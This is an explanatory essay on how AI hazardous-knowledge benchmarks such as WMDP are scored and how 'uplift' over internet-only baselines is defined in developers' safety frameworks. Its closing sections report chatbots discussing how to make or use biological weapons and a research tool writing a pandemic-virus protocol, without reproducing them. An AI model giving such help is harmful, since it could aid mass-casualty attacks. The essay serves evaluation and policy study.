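# Internet-search baselines for AI scores on hazardous-knowledge tests

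## What hazardous-knowledge tests measure and how they are scored

A hazardous-knowledge test is a set of questions whose answers could be relevant to making or using a biological or chemical weapon. AI developers give these tests to their language models, usually before release, and publish the scores in the models' safety reports. One of the best known is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues presented in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 82.2% of the biology questions correctly.

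Scores have risen slightly since GPT-4. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports 90.0% on the same biology questions for Grok 4.6 and 90.9% for the older Grok 4.5. These scores are only loosely comparable with GPT-4's, because xAI ran its models at high thinking effort with the production safeguards off and does not state whether they could search the web. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored between 78.1% and 86.4% in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026).

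A score of 82% or 90% does not by itself show that a model is dangerous. Li and colleagues argued that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that one with a high score is "not necessarily unsafe", because it may know many separate facts and still be unable to combine them into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires.

A low score is reassuring only if the testers got the model's best performance. Otherwise it may reflect poor testing rather than a lack of knowledge. A model may refuse a question it could answer, or answer in a form that the marking program cannot read. Meta tried several sets of standing instructions on each model and reported the highest score. Two models sometimes formatted their multiple-choice answers incorrectly, so Meta used another model to recover the intended answers.

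### Proxy questions

The "proxy" in WMDP's name means that its questions test knowledge close to, but less dangerous than, the knowledge the testers care about.

Test writers can't directly ask whether a model knows a dangerous procedure, because the questions would reveal it. They can instead ask about the background knowledge the procedure requires and about similar, less dangerous procedures. A model that fails on all of these topics almost certainly can't work out the dangerous procedure, but one that passes may or may not be able to.

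Li and colleagues chose WMDP's questions to test knowledge that is a precursor, a component or a neighbour of hazardous knowledge. They place general biology, such as the function of mitochondria, at the harmless end of a range, as knowledge that models should keep. Direct instructions for making a weapon are at the other end. WMDP's questions cover the specialist material in between, which a weapon-maker might need but which does not amount to instructions.

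The testers have a plain reason for keeping the most dangerous questions to themselves. A multiple-choice question with its answer key states a fact, and several hundred of them on one weapon would hand over the useful facts already sorted. The Center for AI Safety, announcing *The WMDP Benchmark*, explained that the project deliberately left out of the public set the questions that expert reviewers judged especially hazardous. In biology there were 122 of these. (The announcement counted 4,157 questions in all, against 3,668 in the paper, so very early WMDP scores may refer to a somewhat different test.)

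Li and colleagues also used the withheld questions to check whether the public ones are good proxies for them. They scored Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on both sets before and after unlearning, a technique that tries to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model. Its accuracy on the public biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, and its accuracy on the private questions was similar to its public accuracy both before and after. This is decent evidence that scores on the public questions track scores on the sensitive ones, though it comes from one small model in two states. Because both sets consist of questions, the result doesn't show whether a good score on either tracks the ability to do anything in a laboratory.

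Other testers keep whole tests private. Meta sorts its biology and chemistry tests into three groups:

- public tests, among them WMDP;
- private tests of dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge that serves ordinary research as well as harm;
- private tests of high-risk work, which map directly onto harmful biological agents or onto deliberate proxies for them.

Keeping the questions private lets test writers ask more directly about the hazardous knowledge of concern, and it keeps the questions out of later models' training data. But outsiders cannot check the questions or repeat the test. Li and colleagues built a public benchmark largely because they thought private testing was holding back research on how to measure and reduce the risk.

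### Answer formats and chance levels

WMDP offers four options, one of them correct, so blind guessing earns 25% on average and the score overstates what the test-taker knows. If someone knows a share *p* of the answers and guesses at the rest, the expected score is *p* + (1 − *p*)/4. Solving for *p* gives about 76% for GPT-4, which scored 82.2%, and about 87% for Grok 4.6, which scored 90.0%. The correction is much larger for low scores, and reduces the unlearned Zephyr-7B's 31.2% to about 8%. The formula assumes that a test-taker either knows an answer or guesses blindly, but real knowledge is seldom all-or-nothing. Someone who can rule out two of the four options and guesses between the other two will get half of such questions right on average without knowing any of the answers.

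The second common format presents a list of statements and asks which of them are true. A harmless example about bread dough might run:

- A. Salt slows fermentation.
- B. Cold dough rises more slowly than warm dough.
- C. Rye flour forms stronger gluten than wheat flour.
- D. Steam in the oven delays the crust.
- E. Yeast gives off oxygen as it ferments sugar.

The correct response is A, B and D. Someone who ticks A, B, D and E has judged four statements out of five correctly and gets nothing, the same as someone who ticks only C. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the company's open-weight model Beam, the rule appears as a formula:

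Accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ **1**[*Ŝᵢ* = *Sᵢ*]

Here *N* is the number of questions, *Sᵢ* is the set of true statements in question *i*, and *Ŝᵢ* is the set the model selected. The bracket is 1 when the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise. Reflection AI applies this rule to three tests with four to ten statements per question. One of them is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a 2025 set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses.

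A person who flips a coin for each of *k* statements has a 1 in 2^*k* chance of getting them all right, which for five statements is 1 in 32, or about 3%. The format also lowers the scores of test-takers with partial knowledge. The table gives the expected score for test-takers who judge each statement correctly 50%, 80% or 90% of the time, under the simplifying assumption that their mistakes are independent.

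| Statements per question | Coin-flipping (50%) | 80% right on each | 90% right on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.3% | 41% | 66% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 33% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 35% |

A score of 50% means different things in the two formats. On four-choice questions, it suggests that the test-taker knows about a third of the material. On five-statement questions, a test-taker has to judge about 87% of the individual statements correctly to reach it. Beam scored 48.5% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, another exact-match test. This is well below the 90% figures for WMDP, but Reflection AI cites a figure from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, that puts the median expert below 33%.

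Comparing one model's scores on two tests does not separate the effect of harder questions from that of stricter marking. xAI reports 67.4% for Grok 4.6 on VCT, nearly 23 points below its WMDP biology score, and both factors may contribute to the gap. A few tests ask for free-form answers instead of offering fixed options. Reflection AI used one in which three other models vote on whether each answer meets an expert's marking guide. Guessing earns almost nothing on this test, but the score also depends on the judging models.

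Small score differences within a single format may also be due to chance. WMDP has 1,273 biology questions, and at a score near 90% the margin of error from the choice of questions alone is about 1.6 percentage points either way. The 0.9-point drop from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 is therefore not evidence that the newer model knows less. Shorter tests have much wider margins. Beam came first among 13 models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test with 61%, but the test has 100 questions, so its margin is near 10 points, and the top five models scored within one point of one another.

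### Closed-book and open-book answering

A test score also depends on what the test-taker may consult. In a closed-book test, people answer only from memory and models only from their trained weights. An open-book test also allows outside sources such as search engines, papers and textbooks.

Most published scores for models on these tests are closed-book, although developers do not always say so. Li and colleagues gave each model the question and its four options, without worked examples or reference material, and counted the letter the model rated most probable as its answer. Reflection AI asked each knowledge question in a single turn without tools. Meta, by contrast, also ran tool-using versions of two parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of biology research questions, and warned that good tools can mask differences between models. Two models that differ widely in what they can recall may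 score similarly once both can search.

A closed-book test is different for people and for models. A person can use only what they have studied and remembered, while a model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text. Reflection AI, for example, trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model cannot open a web page during the test, but it may well have learned the same information from that page or others during training. Its closed-book score therefore partly measures how much public writing it has retained, and comparing it with the score of a person who has no reference material favors the model. A person with a search engine can reach much of the same writing, though more slowly.

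### The four test-takers

Four kinds of test-taker matter for judging danger: a novice, an expert, a model alone, and a person working with the model. A novice has little or no training in the tested field, while an expert is trained in it, so an accomplished chemist may be a novice in virology. The person working with the model may be either. Novices and experts can take the test closed-book or open-book, and human scores differ a good deal between the two formats.

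GPT-4's 82.2% and Grok 4.6's 90.0% are scores for the models alone. Worries about weapons mostly concern a person using the model, and above all whether that person can do something they could not have done otherwise, a gain researchers call uplift. Grok 4.6's score would be the same whether a novice with a search engine also scored 90% on those questions or only 30%.

A model's score also does not show how well a person using it would do. A benchmark supplies a well-posed question and, in the four-choice format, includes the right answer among the options. A novice has to work out what to ask and then decide whether to believe the reply. Even a model that is right nine times in ten does not flag its wrong answers. An expert may do better than the model alone by catching its mistakes, or worse by overruling it when it was right.

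Developers sometimes draw conclusions about people from models' scores alone. xAI concluded from its models' scores on dual-use knowledge that Grok 4.6 offers "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor", but the scores it lists there are all for models. Reflection AI also tested people using Beam. Beam had the top score on the human-pathogen questions, yet nine of the ten novices who worked with it on a written planning exercise scored zero. This shows that the two results can differ widely for the same model. It doesn't show how much was lost between model and user, because planning is harder than answering set questions and only ten people took part.

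## The marginal-uplift argument and the choice of comparison

The marginal-uplift argument holds that a model is dangerous only to the extent that it adds to what people can already use. Search engines, textbooks and published papers would still exist if a developer withheld the model, so help that people could get from those sources anyway does not count against it. As a formula, uplift on a test is

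Uplift = *S*(*B* + *M*) − *S*(*B*)

Here *S* is a person's score, *B* is the set of resources available without the model, and *M* is the model. *S*(*B*) is the counterfactual, the score the same person would have achieved without the model. When *B* is the internet, *S*(*B*) is called the internet-only baseline.

The formula does not include the model's own score. The cases below are invented, and in each one the model alone scores 80%.

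| Invented case | *S*(*B*) | *S*(*B* + *M*) | Uplift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search turns up few of the answers | 30% | 75% | +45 |
| Search turns up nearly all of the answers | 78% | 82% | +4 |
| Search turns up few of the answers, and the person uses the model badly | 30% | 35% | +5 |
| Search turns up nearly all of the answers, and the person believes the model's mistakes | 78% | 74% | −4 |

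A person who can already find nearly everything without the model gains little from it, and so does a person who uses it badly. Practice could increase the second person's gain without any change to the model.

Uplift also can't exceed 100 minus *S*(*B*). Someone who scores 90% with a search engine can gain at most 10 points, however good the model is. A small uplift on an easily searched test is therefore weak evidence about uplift on material that is harder to find.

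Some testers divide the two scores instead of subtracting them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic set a threshold of twice the baseline for its trials with experts. Dividing and subtracting can rank results differently. A rise from 2% to 6% triples the score but adds only 4 points, while a rise from 45% to 80% adds 35 points without doubling the score.

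Taking a test once affects how a person does the second time, so researchers compare the average scores of two groups, one with the model and one without. The difference in averages doesn't show how the gain is spread. A 5-point gain could mean that everyone improved by 5 points, or that one person in ten improved by 50 and the rest not at all. The second case is more worrying if one capable person is enough to cause a disaster.

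### Time saved

Scores can miss much of the help a model gives. Suppose two people both reach 80%, one after ten minutes with a model and the other after ten hours of searching. The uplift in score is zero, but the model has cut the time needed by about 98%. The uplift in time is *T*(*B*) − *T*(*B* + *M*), where *T* is the time a person needs to reach a set score. In this example, it is 9 hours and 50 minutes.

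A determined person with months to spare might not mind ten extra hours on one problem, but a long project contains many such problems. 200 of them would take almost 2,000 extra hours, or about a year of full-time work, and many people would give up before then.

The uplift a study finds depends partly on its time limit. In another invented example, people with the model reach 80% in ten minutes and then stop improving, while people with only a search engine reach 30% after one hour and 80% after ten hours. A one-hour study would find an uplift of 50 points, and a ten-hour study would find none. Short studies can overstate how much a model helps someone willing to search for longer, and long studies can miss the time it saves unless the researchers record how long people take.

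OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), partly allows for this. One of its five criteria for choosing which capabilities to track is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not bring it about with existing tools "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". On this wording, a model that only made an already possible harm much cheaper could still qualify. Working time is a kind of cost, but the criterion doesn't specify how large a saving would matter.

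### The 2023 studies and the marginal-risk framework

The comparison with search became a central issue after two studies in 2023 left it out. In *Can Large Language Models Democratize Access to Dual-Use Biotechnology?*, Soice and colleagues had three groups of three or four students with no scientific training try to get chatbots such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard to help them plan a biological attack. Soice and colleagues took the results to suggest that language models will make agents capable of causing a pandemic accessible to many more people, including some with little laboratory experience.

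Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, objected that Soice and colleagues' study had no baseline for what people could learn from the internet. In terms of the formula, Soice and colleagues observed what people could do with a model but had no internet baseline to subtract from it. Their result fits a large uplift and no uplift equally well. It can establish only that uplift is possible, since students who had learned nothing from the chatbots could hardly have gained any uplift from them. Peppin and colleagues note that Soice and colleagues presented the findings as exploratory.

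Gopal and colleagues' *Will Releasing the Weights of Future Large Language Models Grant Widespread Access to Pandemic Agents?* has the same gap. Participants put requests to two versions of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, one of which the researchers had tuned to remove its safeguards. No group worked with search alone, so the comparison shows the effect of removing safeguards but not what the altered model adds to a search engine.

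Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this criticism into a general method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that anyone who claims that open models create a risk should assess the marginal risk, which is the increase over the risk that existing technologies already pose. Their framework has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
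2. Estimate the existing risk without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the new risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

An uplift measurement contributes to the fourth step but does not settle most of the others. A model might give real uplift for a threat that existing defences would stop anyway, or a small uplift for one that has no defences against it.

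Researchers quickly took up the main point. RAND, a policy research organisation, and OpenAI both published studies in 2024 that included groups with only internet access. In their review, Peppin and colleagues made comparison with the internet their key question about language models and biological risk. Kapoor and Bommasani also co-authored that review, so it is not an independent endorsement of their framework.

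Anterola and colleagues write marginal risk as an equation. For each route *j* by which an attacker might cause harm, the expected yearly harm is

*E*[*Hⱼ*] = *Nⱼ* × *Pⱼ* × *hⱼ*

where *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the expected harm from a success. The harm that AI adds is the difference between the value with AI and the baseline value, summed over all the routes:

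Δ*E*[*H*] = Σ (*E*[*Hⱼ*, with AI] − *E*[*Hⱼ*, baseline])

This has the same form as the uplift formula, with harm in place of test scores. An uplift in knowledge would mainly raise *P*. Saving time could also raise *N*, since more people may attempt something that takes weeks than something that takes years.

A large gain in test score can raise *P* only slightly, because an attacker must get through every stage of an attack. Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each stage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model raises the chance of getting through the knowledge stage from 50% to 90%, while the chance of getting through all the practical stages stays at 1%. The overall chance then rises from 0.5% to 0.9%. That is an increase of only 0.4 percentage points, but it means 80% more successful attacks for the same number of attempts. People may therefore agree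 on every number and still disagree about whether the effect is negligible or serious.

For biological attacks, no one has real values for the equation. Anterola and colleagues note that successful sophisticated attacks are so rare in the modern era that the base rate is effectively zero. Researchers therefore have to ask experts to estimate a hypothetical attacker's chance of success, and they cannot check the estimates against outcomes. A trial with an internet-only group at least measures one part of the problem directly.

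### Baseline wording in developers' frameworks

The choice of baseline matters in practice because several large developers have promised stronger safeguards for models that cross certain capability thresholds. A model may cross a threshold when compared with the tools of five years ago but not when compared with today's.

OpenAI is the most specific about biological and chemical weapons. It published its first policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025 with a second version that dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels. Under the 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

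A 2021 baseline includes search engines, textbooks and scientific papers but no widely used chatbot, because ChatGPT wasn't released until late 2022. With "unlimited access", the imagined person without AI is also fairly well equipped, although the phrase doesn't specify how long that person may search.

The size of the required uplift is also unsettled. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the "High" threshold could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. A model that enabled only 0.01% might not measurably change the average score in a trial.

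OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline for only some of its thresholds. Its "High" threshold for AI that speeds up AI research uses OpenAI researchers' own 2024 baseline, and its cybersecurity thresholds have no stated baseline.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and European legal requirements. It sorts models into tiers, and its second tier for chemical and biological threats repeats the 2021 wording. The description of the tier below doesn't mention a year and covers models that offer "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", as well as those that give minor uplift to experts.

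The difference could cause problems as search engines improve. A model might offer little beyond a 2026 search engine that writes its own AI summaries, but a great deal beyond the tools of 2021. It would then fit the descriptions of both tiers. Researchers also disagree about what the phrase "publicly available information" covers.

OpenAI's wording may soon change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its Astra model neared a critical cybersecurity threshold.

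Anthropic has moved away from naming a baseline. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, compared models with search engines and textbooks. The April 2026 version, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, has a threshold for models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then use, weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The quoted wording does not include a comparison. Anthropic also no longer specifies in advance which test results would show that a model has crossed the threshold. It asks instead for a compelling argument that there is "no significant increase" in the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe. That argument still requires a baseline to measure the increase against, but readers have to infer which one Anthropic means.

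Anthropic acknowledged the problem with the wording in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. It wrote that on a literal reading "many models already" give significant help even to skilled groups pursuing novel weapons, and that it would probably revise the text. One would expect this problem with any threshold that lacks a baseline, since a good university library also gives a skilled group significant help.

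Google DeepMind's threshold in its September 2025 framework covers models that give poorly or moderately resourced actors "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". "Uplift" and "additional" both imply a comparison, but the wording doesn't specify the baseline. Anterola and colleagues record the counterfactual for DeepMind's parallel threshold on cyberattacks as the world "without generative AI".

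The three companies' thresholds describe similar people and similar weapons, and Anterola and colleagues consider them close enough for a common minimum standard to be feasible in principle. But they add that the thresholds so far agree only in their wording. Two companies could run the same trial, get the same scores, and reach opposite conclusions because one compared its model with a baseline from 2021 and the other with a baseline from last month.

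### What each baseline can answer

Researchers and developers can choose from three main baselines: the web before chatbots, today's web with its AI summaries, and the models already available. The table shows what each baseline implies for a new model if people using it score 73%. The numbers are again invented.

| Baseline | Score without the new model | Uplift in points | Question it answers |
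|---|---|---|---|
| Web before chatbots | 30% | 43 | How much have AI models added in total? |
| Today's web, with AI summaries | 45% | 28 | How much does this model add for someone who would otherwise just search? |
| Models already released | 70% | 3 | What does releasing this model change? |

All three answers can be correct at once, so reports of "an uplift of 3 points" and "an uplift of 43 points" may be about the same model and the same people.

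The pre-chatbot web is the closest match for OpenAI's 2021 wording, but researchers can no longer observe it directly. Even if they tell participants to turn off AI summaries and avoid chatbots, search results now include AI-written pages, and participants may remember what chatbots have already taught them. Today's web also contains several years of scientific papers published since 2021. A trial that uses today's web in place of the older one will therefore probably set *S*(*B*) too high and understate AI's total contribution.

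Today's web is much easier to test, and it is what a real person would use, but it increasingly includes the AI help that researchers want to leave out. People in an internet-only group who read an AI summary at the top of their search results are getting help from a language model, even if they never open a chatbot. As search companies put better models behind those summaries, the measured uplift of a separate chatbot will tend to fall even if the chatbot hasn't changed. Readers can interpret an internet-only score only if the researchers report whether participants could see AI summaries.

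Reflection AI chose already released models as the baseline for its open-weight model Beam. It rated Beam's effect on biological and chemical risk as "Limited", which under its policy means that the model does not materially expand the threat "relative to comparable open-weight models". Beam scored 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, only 0.3 points above the runner-up, GLM-5.2, but 30 points above the level that SecureBio gives as exceeding the median score of expert biologists. The score suggests that Beam contributes almost nothing when the baseline is GLM-5.2, but a great deal when the baseline is expert biologists.

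These comparisons use test scores from models and experts, so neither measures uplift in the formula's sense. Measuring uplift over released models requires a trial with people in both groups, and at least one trial has given its comparison group an existing open-weight model.

It also matters which released models go into the baseline. A company that hosts a model can monitor users, block requests and withdraw the model, but once it publishes the weights, people can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Anterola and colleagues represent this difference with a multiplier on expected harm, which is 1 for a model that anyone can reach through a public service and can be higher for open weights. On their account, releasing the weights of a model no better than an existing hosted one could still add risk. A baseline of hosted models could miss that added risk. Reflection AI avoids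 this problem by using other open-weight models as its baseline, at least if people can copy and alter those models in the same way.

### The moving-baseline objection

A baseline of already released models moves with every release, and critics worry that many small steps will then add up without anyone noticing. Write *S*₀ for people's score before chatbots and *S*₁ to *Sₙ* for their scores after each successive release. The uplift from release *i* is *Sᵢ* − *Sᵢ*₋₁, and adding up all the releases gives

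(*S*₁ − *S*₀) + (*S*₂ − *S*₁) + … + (*Sₙ* − *Sₙ*₋₁) = *Sₙ* − *S*₀

The total uplift across releases can always be calculated, but the danger is that nobody is responsible for calculating it. Suppose developers agree to add safeguards only when a release raises people's scores by 5 points or more, and ten releases in a row raise them by 4 points each. Scores would rise from 30% to 70% without triggering any safeguards.

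The problem is worse because small differences are hard to detect statistically. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 20 points, a trial needs roughly 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point uplift at the usual 5% significance level. It needs only about six in each group to detect the accumulated 40-point uplift. Ten well-conducted trials of ordinary size, each comparing a model with its predecessor, could therefore all find no significant uplift.

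Competition between companies could have the same effect. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' policies and found that several measure risk relative to competitors. They warn that this could let standards weaken collectively over time. Each company can justify a release by pointing to a rival's model. Stelling and colleagues want companies to state how much risk they will accept, partly because a fixed statement makes later weakening visible. All twelve companies scored below 25% on that part of the assessment.

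Defenders of a moving baseline reply that a fixed one does not measure what a release decision would change. If anyone can already download a model that helps people score 70%, withholding one that would help them score 73% leaves them at 70%, not at the 30% they scored with the pre-chatbot web. A comparison with 2021 would attribute all 43 points to the new model, although it added only 3. A fixed baseline also cannot distinguish between models that have all passed it. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" in biology as a precaution in 2025 and did the same with GPT-5.5 in 2026, but the label does not show how much the newer model added.

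This reply is right about the effect of a single release, provided the older models stay available. That is a safe assumption for open-weight models, since nobody can recall the copies. It is much weaker for hosted models, whose owners could still withdraw them or improve their safeguards. A company that counts a rival's poorly protected hosted model as part of the baseline is treating a correctable mistake as permanent. The argument is weaker still when the earlier models are the company's own, because the company is then using its past releases to excuse its next one.

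The two sides are partly arguing about different decisions. A fixed baseline is better for deciding whether models of a given ability need safeguards at all, and a moving one is better for estimating what one more release would change. Developers could publish both figures, and the gap between them would show how much of the total uplift had come from earlier models.

OpenAI already uses both kinds of baseline in its 2025 framework. It compares a model with the 2021 tools to decide whether the model reaches the "High" level. But if another developer releases a "High" or "Critical" system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, reasoning that the rival has already raised the risk. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and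 keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI included the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom, and it does prevent OpenAI from copying the least careful company. But it doesn't set a fixed minimum, because the level OpenAI has to stay above falls if the rival weakens its safeguards further. The main protection is then the judgement that each adjustment adds no meaningful risk, and a series of such judgements can miss the accumulated change, as can happen with a series of small uplifts.

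## What the published sources of test questions show

One can argue, without testing anyone, that a model adds little. If experts wrote a hazardous-knowledge test from published papers, the argument goes, then by design a passing score shows only that the model can supply information anyone could have read without it. WMDP is a good case for examining this argument because Li and colleagues described how they wrote its questions and how they chose which to leave out.

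### The construction of WMDP

Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 developing the questions. The academics and consultants who wrote them began with a threat model for each field, which described the stages a malicious person would go through and how a language model might help. They then wrote questions that such a person might face in those stages.

In the biology stages, a person chooses a threat, obtains a design, builds it, tests it and learns from the results, repeating the cycle until they release it. Li and colleagues noted how public the knowledge was for several stages. The questions on choosing a threat cover past weapons programmes, which they describe as publicly available online, and previously published research on enhancing pathogens. The questions on building cover the reconstruction of viruses and ways of widening access to pathogens. Li and colleagues say a low-skilled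 actor can readily get most of the knowledge in these areas from "routine online sources". They added nothing on release beyond the historical material, because more detail might have been sensitive.

WMDP's questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge. Suppose that knowledge were a bakery's secret croissant recipe. A precursor question might ask why layers of butter make dough rise. A neighbour question might ask about ordinary puff pastry, which is similar but not secret. A component question might ask about one step of the recipe, such as how to keep butter cold while folding the dough.

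Li and colleagues based many of the biology questions on journal papers, all from PubMed, the US index of biomedical research. They also collected these papers for use in their unlearning experiments. They acknowledge that many of the questions came from open-access papers, which the models had probably seen in training.

The questions then went through several checks:

1. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality.
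2. Experts flagged any question they considered sensitive, and Li and colleagues immediately removed it.
3. Two further experts judged whether each biology and chemistry question was sensitive, because most of the concerns were about those fields.
4. Outside lawyers helped to assess the set against US export controls, including the rules on arms.

These checks select questions for low harm, not for how easily their answers can be looked up. A reviewer might pass a harmless question whose answer appears in only one obscure paper, and reject a dangerous one whose answer is on the first page of search results. The remark about routine online sources is also a judgement, made without measuring how often people found the answers.

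*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), a model safety assessment, presents the filtering as a strength because it lets the test measure danger "without itself becoming a source of harmful information". But the filtering is also why people doubt the test, since an answer safe enough to publish on a public website can't help an attacker much by itself.

### The argument from public sources

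The argument has three premises:

1. The answers to the test questions are in published sources.
2. A motivated novice can find what is in published sources.
3. A model adds little by supplying what a novice can find anyway.

If all three are true, a model can score 90% and still give a novice very little uplift on the tested material.

The claim that published sources contain the answers is well supported for WMDP's biology questions, given where the writers got the questions. *RippleBench* (2025), a project on the side effects of removing knowledge from models, used a program to reduce the 1,273 biology questions to 584 topics, or 503 after removing duplicates, and match them to Wikipedia articles. The articles contained enough facts to generate 2,466 new questions, almost five per topic, so Wikipedia covers the test's subjects quite thoroughly. But because the new questions came from the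 articles, they don't show that Wikipedia contains the answers to WMDP's own questions.

However, Li and colleagues included some tacit knowledge, such as how to troubleshoot a failing experiment. Scientists often learn this from one another, and papers may leave it out.

For private tests, outsiders often can't check whether the answers are public. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports with STREAM, a proposed reporting standard. One example is a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons that Anthropic gave to Claude Opus 4. The description mentions "specific steps of the weaponization pathway" but doesn't make clear whether the questions require simple recall or something harder. Under STREAM, developers would publish one sample question with its answer, which would reveal a good deal about the test while keeping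 the other questions private.

A model saves time by supplying facts that can be found elsewhere, but it is reasonable to claim that it otherwise adds little. Most of the disagreement is about whether a motivated novice can find and use the information in published sources.

### From published to usable

"Publicly available" can mean several things. Consider a home baker whose rye bread keeps coming out sticky.

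| Level | What it requires | In the bread example |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Someone has written the answer down | Cereal scientists have reported that flour from sprouted grain has high levels of an enzyme that breaks down starch and makes bread sticky |
| Findable | The person knows what to search for and can open the source | A search for "sticky bread" turns up advice to bake it longer, while the useful term is "falling number", a measure of the enzyme's activity |
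| Understandable | The person can interpret the source | A low falling number means that enzyme activity is high |
| Assembled | The person can combine the facts into steps that work | The baker has to adjust the flour, the acidity of the dough and the baking time together, because they affect one another |

WMDP's sources show that most of its biology answers are published. For the argument to hold, those answers must at least be findable, and an attacker would also have to understand and assemble them.

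Finding an answer is hardest for people who don't know what to ask. An AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to test a chatbot before its release, and he recalled that it answered questions "that I hadn't thought to ask it" (*AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, The Star, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times). If an expert can miss a relevant question, a novice with a search engine will probably miss more. But Relman didn't name the chatbot, and the newspaper withheld the details, so outsiders can't judge how good or obscure its suggestions were.

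A person can also find a source and be unable to use it. For Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a reporter with a PhD in neuroscience looked up a harmless protein in the public database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures. The reporter found the entry easily but couldn't make much sense of its codes and confidence scores. A chatbot could have explained the terms, the reporter noted, but doing anything with them would still have taken an exhausting amount of work. This is only one person's experience.

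Small differences in how well people find and understand individual facts grow when a project depends on many facts. Suppose a project requires 20 facts and fails if any is wrong. Someone who gets each fact right 90% of the time has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of getting them all right, while someone who gets each one right 99% of the time has an 82% chance. A test that scores the questions separately would show an uplift of only 9 points, although the chance of getting all 20 right would rise by 70 points. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that errors are independent and go uncaught. Real people can check their work, which would narrow the gap. Even so, an internet-only score of 90% on separate questions wouldn't establish that people can put the answers together.

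Putting the information together is also different from doing the laboratory work. In The Star, Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared making a virus to taking apart and reassembling a Swiss watch, and doubted that a do-it-yourself builder could manage it. If he is right, a novice with perfect instructions would probably still fail. He was more worried about experienced people using AI.

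Li and colleagues expected the related objection that attackers are held back mainly by a lack of equipment and materials. They replied that automation and outsourcing may make these easier to get, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around these obstacles. They added that knowledge of more dangerous agents raises the expected damage even while the obstacles remain. These are good reasons to care about what attackers know, but they don't bear on whether an attacker could have learned the same things from a search engine.

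### The "publicly available" dispute

AI companies have answered their critics by arguing that the information is already public. The Star describes more than a dozen conversations, shared with the Times by biosecurity experts, in which chatbots discussed how to make or use biological weapons. Several came from Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI and co-wrote the WMDP paper.

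All three companies involved replied that the chats didn't contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Beyond that, their answers differed:

- Google said that its biology experts had reviewed Esvelt's chats with an earlier Gemini model and found the information publicly available and not harmful.
- OpenAI made a similar point about a physician whom police in India accused of plotting a poison attack. It said that, going by public reports, he had sought information already accessible online.
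- Anthropic's Alexandra Sanderford argued that there is an enormous difference between plausible-sounding text and what someone would need in order to act.

SFist, summarising the same reporting, attributes the public-information defence to all three companies. Google's reply implies that the user could have got the information elsewhere. Sanderford's argument is about a separate question, whether the text would be enough to succeed with, wherever it came from. How easy the text is to find by searching doesn't determine whether it would be enough.

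Google's reply is also limited as evidence, because a company's biologists can confirm that the facts in a chat are published but can't judge from the chat alone whether a novice would have found and understood them. Experts know the search terms and can recognise a good source, so they may underestimate how hard the search would be for someone else.

Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, had already answered the general argument in Transformer. He sees a stark difference between typing one question and getting a synthesised answer, and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". In terms of the bread example, he accepts that the information is published but denies that most people could find and assemble it.

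One of the conversations in The Star fits Götting's description well. A scientist asked Google's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up the results, for a protocol for making a virus that once caused a pandemic. The scientist found errors in the 8,000-word answer but thought it could still have significantly helped someone with malicious intent. Because the tool works from web searches, much of the material was presumably already public, and the tool helped by collecting and organizing it. Google said its newest models would no longer answer this request.

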